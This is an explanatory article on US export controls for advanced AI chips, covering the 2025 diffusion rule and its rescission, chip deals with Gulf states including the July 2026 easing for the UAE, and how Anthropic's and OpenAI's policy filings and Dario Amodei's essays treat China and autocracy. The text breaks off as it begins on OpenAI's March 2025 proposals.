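# Anthropic and OpenAI on chip export controls and Gulf money

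## Chip export controls, the diffusion rule and the Gulf states

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American artificial intelligence companies. Both have asked the US government to restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI systems run on, arguing in part that powerful AI would be dangerous in authoritarian hands. Both have investors or business partners in the Persian Gulf monarchies, and OpenAI has arranged to use data centres there.

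Whether those positions are consistent depends a good deal on what the controls forbid, whom they restrict, and their stated purpose. US export controls require a licence to send certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale outright. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them, and has repeatedly rewritten the rules on AI chips since 2022. In under three years, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went from needing a licence for advanced chips to sharing an export category with NATO allies.

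### Why chips matter, and how a licence works

Developers train an AI model by running text and other data through thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and then need more of these processors to answer users' requests. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. People in the field call the chips and the data centres that house them "compute". According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and 50,000 of the later H100 chips cost about $1.25 billion.

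Chips are harder to move across borders than ideas or code, and in 2025 a buyer shut out by the United States had few other suppliers. CSIS judged China's Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. Winter-Levy (2025) noted in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that Huawei also did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. A government that decides who may buy Nvidia's products therefore has a large influence on who builds the most capable AI systems and where those systems are located. Its control is incomplete because a permitted buyer can pass chips on to a forbidden one, or let the forbidden one use them over the internet, which officials call diversion.

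BIS manages that risk through export licences. It gives each sensitive product a classification number and sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close allies, while D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter has to establish what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Some combinations need no licence. Others qualify for a "licence exception", a standing permission with conditions and paperwork. For the rest, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS consults other departments before deciding. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat applications, whether with a "presumption of denial", case-by-case review or a promise of favourable treatment. The location of a buyer's headquarters can also matter, so a sale to a Chinese company's branch in Dubai needs a licence as if the customer were in China.

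BIS can also approve a licence with conditions. For example, it may require the buyer to secure its buildings in a certain way or turn away Chinese customers. These conditions are part of the licence, so BIS gives them up when it drops the licence requirement. Much of the argument over the Gulf is about losing them.

### The Gulf buyers

The Gulf monarchies want large numbers of chips and can pay for them. Their oil and gas revenue has financed several sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Mubadala belongs to Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's emirates, and the Qatar Investment Authority belongs to Qatar. In 2024, Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up MGX, a newer state-backed Abu Dhabi investor that focuses on AI and other technology. G42 builds data centres, sells cloud computing through its subsidiary Core42, and is the usual local partner for American AI ventures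 in the UAE.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, as The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* notes. Such overlap is normal in the UAE's political system. The country is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler, and the ruler of Abu Dhabi serves as president. There are no political parties. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, is an advisory body. The rulers appoint half of its forty members and select the electorate that chooses the other half. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries every year on political rights and civil liberties, classes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as "Not Free", the lowest of its three grades.

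Washington began restricting chip sales to the Gulf states mainly because it was worried about China. The Biden administration had cut off China's supply in October 2022, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *Trump’s AI thaw*, published by the European think tank ECFR, reports that both states had built deep technology ties with Chinese firms and describes the new requirement as an effective bar on Nvidia's flagship chips. US officials feared that Chinese institutions would rent computing power in the region or set up data centres there behind shell companies. Gulf projects stalled, and Chinese suppliers stepped in and offered AI platforms with few conditions.

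After months of negotiations, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and Washington granted licences for the chips in return. Winter-Levy reports that Microsoft and the Biden administration both regarded this as an achievement because it had pulled an important swing state away from China's technology companies. But the negotiations had frustrated almost everyone involved, and officials could not imagine repeating them country by country.

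### The diffusion rule

Their answer was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The rule applied worldwide, and exporters had until 15 May to comply. In its preamble, published in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS listed the risks of military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and human rights violations "such as through mass surveillance". A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added a concern about offshoring AI data centres that would otherwise have been built in the United States. Winter-Levy likewise writes that officials did not want American technology companies to move computing power to states that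 were neither democracies nor allies.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy without limit:

- the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, namely Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom;
- Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which matter to the chip industry itself;
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

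The bottom tier included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS presumed denial of applications for these countries. The remaining countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, were in the middle tier.

All eighteen allies in the top tier are democracies, but being a democracy was not enough to qualify. India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland were in the middle tier with the Gulf monarchies and Yemen. CSIS infers that there was also an unofficial test of whether a country's export controls and enforcement matched America's. On that reading, the Gulf states were in the middle tier because they were outside the Western intelligence-sharing circle and chips might leak from them. The preamble mentions the surveillance risk, but that risk did not determine which countries went in which tier.

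Each country in the middle tier received an allowance of computing power equal to 49,901 H100 chips, to last until the end of 2027. BIS measured the allowance by total processing performance rather than the number of chips, so faster chips used it up sooner. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington to bring its export controls and technology security into line with American practice. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count against the allowance. The White House expected most orders to be this small, many of them from universities and hospitals.

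Companies with larger plans could seek advance approval as a "validated end user". Firms from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for the universal form, which covered most of the world. It allowed an American cloud company such as Microsoft to build in the Gulf, provided it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company such as G42 could apply for the national form, which required it to meet demanding physical and cyber security standards and give assurances that it would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance.

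Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi with no special status orders 1,000 H100s for a medical research centre. The order is under the threshold, so the seller needs no licence. BIS gets a notification, and the UAE's allowance stays at 49,901.

Later in 2025 the same company wants 200,000 H100s for a data centre that will rent out computing power. This time it needs a licence, and every chip BIS approves counts against the national allowance, which is only a quarter of the order. If the UAE signs the government agreement, the allowance rises to about 100,000, which would still cover only half the order and leave nothing for any other buyer in the country until 2028. The company therefore applies to become a national validated end user. It has to satisfy the US departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, which will closely examine whether it has removed Chinese suppliers from its systems.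 If they approve, the company receives its own allocation, which doesn't count against the country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. CSIS puts the ceiling on that allocation at about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. The company can therefore have its 200,000 chips, but it must wait until 2026 for half of them and meet American security requirements throughout. Alternatively, it can rent computing power from an American firm with universal status.

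The diffusion rule allowed very large orders, but with conditions and delays. It also loosened restrictions on small purchases by Gulf buyers, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023 and would now be able to buy small quantities without one. The UAE already had an understanding with Washington and the Microsoft partnership, and CSIS thought it was well placed to win the national status.

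### Critics and rescission

Nvidia and Oracle, an American cloud company, fought the rule hard. Nvidia called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" in a statement carried by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than the 7 per cent limit would have allowed.

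Their strategic argument is worth considering apart from their interest in it. They said that if the United States made most of the world wait for chips, most of the world would buy from China. Officials replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself and was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones, so it had few to export. The officials seem to have been right about 2025, but their argument was bound to weaken as Chinese production grew, and nobody could say how fast.

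CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, which had loyally backed American security policy, to resent being placed in the middle tier. It also expected that rich states with AI ambitions would not let Washington keep them a generation behind forever, and might build a modest technology base of their own, independent of both great powers. Because the rule exempted openly published models, it also gave these states a reason to favour open models, an area where Chinese developers were strong. The caps would also become more restrictive each year as chips improved. The allowance of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to some 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s and, by CSIS's estimate, to only about 6,400 of the chips likely to be standard in 2027. The caps never took effect, so it is impossible to know how governments would have responded.

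The diffusion rule also had supporters. The House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic later filed comments supporting the rule, while OpenAI proposed its own three-tier scheme.

On 12 May 2025, three days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department gave reasons close to the industry's. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by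 the law firm Morrison Foerster. A year later the text was still in the regulations, though guidance from BIS (2026), dated 31 May, describes a policy of not enforcing it.

Rescinding the diffusion rule removed the cap on chip exports to the Gulf but left the licence requirement in place. That requirement dated from 2023, before the diffusion rule, and BIS continued to enforce it for country group D:4, which still included the UAE. From then on, the size of a Gulf order depended on what the administration chose to license.

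### From the May 2025 deals to the July 2026 easing

The administration chose to license chip exports on a large scale. Days after the announcement, President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and unveiled a series of chip deals. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* observed that the administration had not disclosed many of the terms and perhaps had not settled them. A preliminary agreement with the UAE covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, whereas the diffusion rule would have allowed the whole country 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 alone stood to receive far more than the old limits allowed. The following week OpenAI, G42 and their partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American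 companies.

Most objections concerned China, but some concerned the buyers. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance and repression, and that Washington was taking a long-term risk by supplying it.

Delivery was slow. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, only in November 2025, and attached security conditions (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). Officials had argued over licences for companies like G42, partly because they might serve Chinese customers.

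The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, in a campaign the Americans named Operation Epic Fury, and the UAE helped. Emirati officials, who had lobbied for chips for years, went directly to the White House soon after the fighting started, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by The Jerusalem Post. On 10 July BIS moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into A:5. The press presented this as a reward for help in the war, and the rule largely supports that. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury". It also cited decades of cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's work on its own export controls.

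The UAE is now the only member of that group outside the international export control regimes, as Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in it. Some coverage called the UAE "licence-free" without qualification, which goes too far. The law firm note Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* stresses that BIS must approve recipients by name. For advanced chips the position is this:

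| Buyer in the UAE | Position under the rule of 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, Anthropic among them | Licence needed, unless BIS adds the company to the list on request |

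G42 and Core42 have until April 2027 to become American companies. If they do not, they must apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight of it.

Leber and colleagues doubt that the United States got much in return. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. Export licences had limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, but approved buyers no longer need those licences. Leber and colleagues also expect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to become harder to protect from theft, because the US government now sees less of what happens in the Gulf and has less authority to intervene. BIS said that the UAE had committed to match its projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure,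 but this is a financial return, and the critics had asked about security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that help against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

Others suspected a private motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denied any conflict of interest. Because of these ties, people close to the decision stood to gain from good relations with Abu Dhabi, but the ties do not show that this led to the decision, which the war is enough to explain.

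BIS did not mention how the UAE treats its own population in its reasons. The diffusion rule would have required a large Emirati buyer seeking special status to promise not to use its chips for mass surveillance. The July list contains no such promise, and it includes the UAE's government agencies and armed forces.

### Controls on China in late 2026

The United States still controls chip exports to China, though on easier terms for some chips than in 2025. In January 2026 BIS ended the presumption of denial for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, then one generation behind the company's best, and it now reviews those applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including proof of sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an independent American laboratory. The rule's text in the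 Federal Register also requires applicants to name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

Export controls had long been weak against remote use, because a Chinese company that could not import chips could often rent the same chips in a third country. BIS (2026) described a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, as meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted American companies operating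 there. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in a country group for which chips need a licence.

The November rule probably also applies to the UAE, because BIS framed it as an end-use control and in July kept such controls in force even for the buyers on its Emirati list. If it does, G42 or an American company in Abu Dhabi would need a licence for chips meant to serve a Chinese customer on a large scale. That would close part of the gap that Leber and colleagues described in August, though how much will depend on what BIS accepts as "significant".

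## What Anthropic asked the US government to do

Anthropic sent its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025, sixteen days before exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule. The company asked the department to keep the rule, apply it on schedule and make it stricter. About two weeks later, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The comment is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but we can infer little from it about the company's influence.

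### The arguments in the April 2025 comment

Anthropic's argument started from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Since 2010, developers had doubled the computing power used for notable AI systems about every six months. If the pattern held, the country with the most chips would have the best models.

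Anthropic also thought there was little time, because it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. The company wrote that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The controls would also become more effective every year, because the rule held restricted countries to a fixed level of chip performance while American chips kept improving. By 2027, a country using older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model.

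Anthropic believed China could not make up the difference itself. Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 910C, delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only a fifth of the Ascend 910B chips produced were free of defects, a share that had not improved in five years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had said the chip embargo was his main constraint. Anthropic also cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that, since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power they used for training fivefold each year, while Chinese developers had increased theirs threefold.

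The manufacturing problem is the most telling of these facts, because it limits how many chips China can have. Power efficiency matters less in China. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's own later paper on competition with China, lists abundant and cheap energy among Chinese strengths. The Epoch figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, about a year before the US government cut off AI chips, so those controls may have prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it.

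Anthropic wanted a worldwide licence requirement because Chinese firms could set up shell companies in third countries and buy chips there. Its best example came from Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to pass servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Other examples were poor. One smuggler hid processors in a false pregnancy belly, but they were Intel Alder Lake chips, made for personal computers, according to the headline Anthropic cites. Another operation moved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost roughly $24,000 by Anthropic's own figures. That operation also ran through South Korea, which could buy unlimited chips under the diffusion rule.

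Later evidence has supported the general point better than the examples. By May 2026, Anthropic could cite a federal case charging three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Anthropic's other main argument in the comment was that, without limits, data centres would be built overseas, where governments offered money and power. It wrote that there were too few chips and grid components to build both in the United States and overseas in the near term, and that some governments would offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build on their territory. The US share of world chip production had already fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and lithium batteries, which Americans had first developed. Within three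 to five years, Anthropic wrote, the country might depend on foreign data centres to serve its own AI users. Anthropic did not name the governments, but the article it cites on this point is about data centres in the Middle East.

A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, suggests that ordinary incentives would not draw data centres abroad. Computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. Cheap land and labour therefore save little, and a subsidy has to be very large to change the choice of site. This weakens Anthropic's argument about most countries, but much less so about the Gulf monarchies, whose governments are among the few that can afford such subsidies.

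Anthropic also stood to benefit from limits on foreign buyers. It described American AI developers as short of chips, and the limits would have left more chips for companies like itself.

Anthropic thought the rule could bring foreign money to the United States by restricting chip supply abroad. Other nations with AI ambitions, it wrote, could then get large amounts of advanced computing power only by investing in American infrastructure and complying with American export controls. This overstated the restriction, because the rule would have let an approved foreign company build up hundreds of thousands of H100s by the end of 2027. Anthropic wanted to limit data centres in places like the Gulf, and it counted foreign states' investment in American data centres as a benefit. That July, in a memo to staff, Amodei defended seeking Gulf investment for Anthropic itself.

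### What Anthropic wanted changed

Anthropic asked the department to leave the rule and its deadlines in force while revising the text. It warned that any pause would give Chinese firms time to stockpile chips. It pointed to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China under the earlier limits. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the administration restricted the chip in April 2025.

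Anthropic also wanted to lower the threshold for licence-free orders from the middle tier, which was 1,700 chips, or around $40 million per order. It explained in its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), that a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit. Anthropic left the new number to the government's End-User Review Committee. It also asked for more money, analysts and monitoring at BIS to enforce the controls.

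The request that bears most directly on the Gulf concerned very large data centres. Before a country at high risk of chip smuggling could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, Anthropic wanted Washington to require an agreement with its government. The country would have to:

1. align its export control system with that of the United States;
2. take security measures against chip smuggling and against remote use of computing power by China;
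3. stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

Nearly eight weeks earlier, Anthropic (2025) had proposed almost identical agreements in a submission to the White House, which was collecting views for an AI policy plan. The security measures in that submission covered only smuggling. The later version added remote use, so Anthropic had identified this gap before BIS tried to close it in November 2026.

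All three conditions concern export controls, diversion or the Chinese military, and none covers how the host government treats its own people. A monarchy could sign such an agreement, host 200,000 chips and use some to monitor its critics without breaking the terms. Anthropic presented the agreements as a way for countries with good security to get more chips, so it was not asking the US government to keep large data centres out of the Gulf altogether.

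The diffusion rule contained one relevant safeguard, the assurance about human rights that a large foreign buyer had to give to win special status. By asking the department to preserve the rule, Anthropic was in effect asking it to preserve that assurance, but Anthropic did not mention the assurance or suggest adding anything similar to the government agreements.

### Autocracy in the company's filings

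In its April comment, Anthropic wrote about "adversaries", "America's rivals" and, above all, China, and it wanted Americans to develop AI "in alignment with American values and interests". It did not base its argument on autocracy, and the words "autocracy", "authoritarian" and "democratic" do not appear in the comment. The public summary uses the same vocabulary.

The intended reader may explain some of this. Anthropic was writing to a department of the Trump administration, which was likely to be more receptive to an appeal to American dominance than to an appeal to democracy. Anthropic also twice credited the first Trump administration with correctly diagnosing the competition with China.

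But the March submission went to the same administration, and in it Anthropic did warn about "authoritarian regimes". It wrote that some of them were courting American AI companies with promises of abundant, low-cost energy, and cited two articles about data centres in the Middle East. The harms it described were mostly to American companies and their technology, such as stolen intellectual property, poor security, and disruption or coercion by foreign powers. It did not discuss what the rulers might do to their own subjects with the computing power. As a remedy, it proposed that the United States add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, so that developers would have less reason to leave.

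Anthropic repeated its warning about relocation in July 2025, in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It said that a shortage of power might push American developers overseas and expose sensitive technology to "foreign adversaries", but it no longer mentioned authoritarian regimes. Its main complaint about chips was that the administration had reversed itself and would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

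### Autocracy in Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei put the case differently under his own name. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered even more, and gave their purpose as "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development".

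He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips, but China might not. If China did get them, both countries would advance extremely rapidly in science and technology. China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Even a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

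Most of that reasoning would hold whatever China's form of government. Amodei brought up autocracy when he explained why American leadership would be better. DeepSeek's researchers seemed to him smart and curious, but they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. He added in a footnote that he wanted to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science, medicine and daily life.

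He stated the principle more broadly in February 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. "The concern here is authoritarian systems of government, wherever they exist," he said, adding that his view would have been completely different if China had liberalised over the previous ten or fifteen years. That principle would also cover the Gulf monarchies. Two months later, Anthropic made a much narrower request to the Commerce Department.

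Amodei addressed such countries directly a year later, though without naming any in the Gulf. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026 on the dangers of AI, argued that dictators are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders. Powerful AI could remove the limit. He described armies of autonomous drones, surveillance able to make sense of all electronic communication, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advice on strategy. He then listed the actors who worried him, in order of severity:

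1. the Chinese Communist Party;
2. democracies that are competitive in AI;
3. non-democratic countries with large data centres;
4. AI companies.

His description of non-democratic hosts fits the Gulf states closely. He considered them a lesser risk because they generally have no companies that produce leading models, and most are less repressive than China. But some have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and a government could in principle seize one and use the AI inside for its own ends.

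In a footnote, Amodei gave reasons for building data centres in such countries anyway. The data centres might help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies controlled them, and he thought they posed little risk unless they were very large. On balance, he advised "caution" about building very large ones where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are less well established.

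That is milder than his advice on China, which was that the United States should sell it no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. His account of the risk is also incomplete, because a government does not need to seize a data centre if a company it controls already owns the building, or if it can buy AI services from the operator. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI-enabled autocracy is worth preventing even if no country dominates the world, because a population without powerful AI of its own would find such a government very difficult to overthrow. That reasoning applies to a small monarchy as well as to China, although the scale differs.

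Amodei spoke about China again at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. The administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, which he called "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, so on this question Amodei was willing to oppose the commercial interest of one of his backers.

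### The 2026 proposals

By May 2026 the company was using much of Amodei's language. Its *2028* paper said that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with democratically elected governments. The paper said it focused on China because the Chinese Communist Party was the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and because China was the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories close to the frontier. It cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

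Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because Chinese laboratories have smuggled chips, used restricted chips in foreign data centres, and trained their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Beijing then deploys AI faster across its economy and armed forces and supplies cheap data centres to much of the world.

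To reach the better outcome, Anthropic asked Washington to tighten controls on chips, chipmaking tools and foreign data centres, fund enforcement, and act against distillation. It also asked the administration to promote exports of American AI, including hardware, so that Chinese suppliers could not establish themselves first. In April 2025 Anthropic had wanted the coming construction to take place "in America and by American firms", but now it also wanted American infrastructure spread abroad. It proposed no conditions on how the receiving governments treat their citizens.

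Amodei proposed such a condition the following month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He criticised the habit of treating AI as trade policy and trying to spread American technology as widely as possible. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and jointly deny them to adversaries. As a first step, he supported two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

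Coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he recommended for the United States. These included a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a requirement that such weapons be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the standards.

This goes well beyond the three conditions of April 2025, because it would make access to chips depend partly on how a government treats its own people. The UAE would struggle to qualify if the coalition applied the standards strictly, since its Federal National Council is only advisory. Amodei was inconsistent about whom he would shut out. In one sentence he proposed denying the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. A friendly Gulf monarchy outside the coalition would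 lose access under the broader wording but might keep it under the narrower one.

The coalition also departs from Anthropic's earlier wish to concentrate data centres in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment argued that same month that no democracy, including the United States, could build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and it wanted democracies to pool their land, power, capital and supply chains. The diffusion rule, by contrast, had put Poland and India in the same tier as the Gulf monarchies, and Anthropic had not objected.

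### Objections to the case for controls

People concerned with AI safety have long warned that a race between countries would make developers careless, and export controls can seem to intensify that race. In an interview for ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with that concern.

Amodei replied that the worst situation is one in which the United States and China are level, because neither can then risk stopping to make its systems safe. Anyone who proposes safety legislation in Washington hears that China will jump ahead, and he thought that argument "absolutely correct". A country can gain a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding back its rival, as export controls do. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. One law could make all American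 companies slow down together, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

Amodei made the same case in 2026. In his January essay he called the lead a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Amodei said that if the United States did not sell the chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

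The plan depends on having a long lead and on being willing to give up part of it. Hassabis said in Davos that China was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). That May, Anthropic estimated the lead to be "at least several months". Six months of extra care could use up the whole lead. The willingness may also be lacking, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected the controls and regulation he wanted.

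His two uses for a lead also conflict. In the DeepSeek essay, he valued a temporary lead partly because AI could turn it into a lasting one. To do that, a country has to use its lead to build better AI quickly, so it cannot use the same months to go slowly.

Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years, but he expects the critical period to end by 2030 at the latest, so in his view a delay would be enough. He also thinks the United States cannot get China "addicted" to American chips, because Beijing is determined to build its own industry whatever the United States sells. Anthropic points out that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls began.

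That is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but it does not show that they leave Huawei's sales unchanged. The argument for delay also depends on a forecast of when the decisive systems will arrive. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the United States may face a mature Chinese chip industry that gained customers partly because of US restrictions. Amodei has said he would oppose chip sales to China even on a longer timescale, because they would strengthen China in the meantime.

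Other critics say DeepSeek's success proves that controls do not work, or that they teach Chinese engineers to manage with less. Amodei answered that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and that its model performed close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop purchases on that scale, and that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $100 billion. He also argued that more efficient methods do not reduce the demand for chips, because companies put the savings into training more capable models.

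These are reasonable points about DeepSeek, but Anthropic's wider case has become hard to test, because the company credits the controls when Chinese laboratories fall behind and blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation when they keep up. A fairer test would be whether they fall further behind after Washington closes a particular loophole. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad may eventually allow such a test.

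*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the argument from autocracy itself. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. It also notes that Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The technology news site 404 Media raised a related doubt about the DeepSeek essay in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, which describes the choice on offer as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

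Amodei argues that a country with powerful AI could overwhelm countries without it. This would also be true of the United States, as he partly accepts. He ranks democracies second among the dangers and would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. But his case against autocracies also rests on what they could do to their own people. The Gulf monarchies are unlikely to overpower the United States with AI, but with enough computing power they could use it against their own populations.

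## What OpenAI asked the US government to do

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for an AI policy plan on 13 March 2025, about a week after Anthropic sent its own. Lehane (2025), the vice president for global affairs who signed them, asked the Trump administration to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but sort countries into them differently. He wanted many more countries in the top tier, no national caps on computing power there, and a government campaign to sell American AI abroad. Controls on China would stay and might become stricter.

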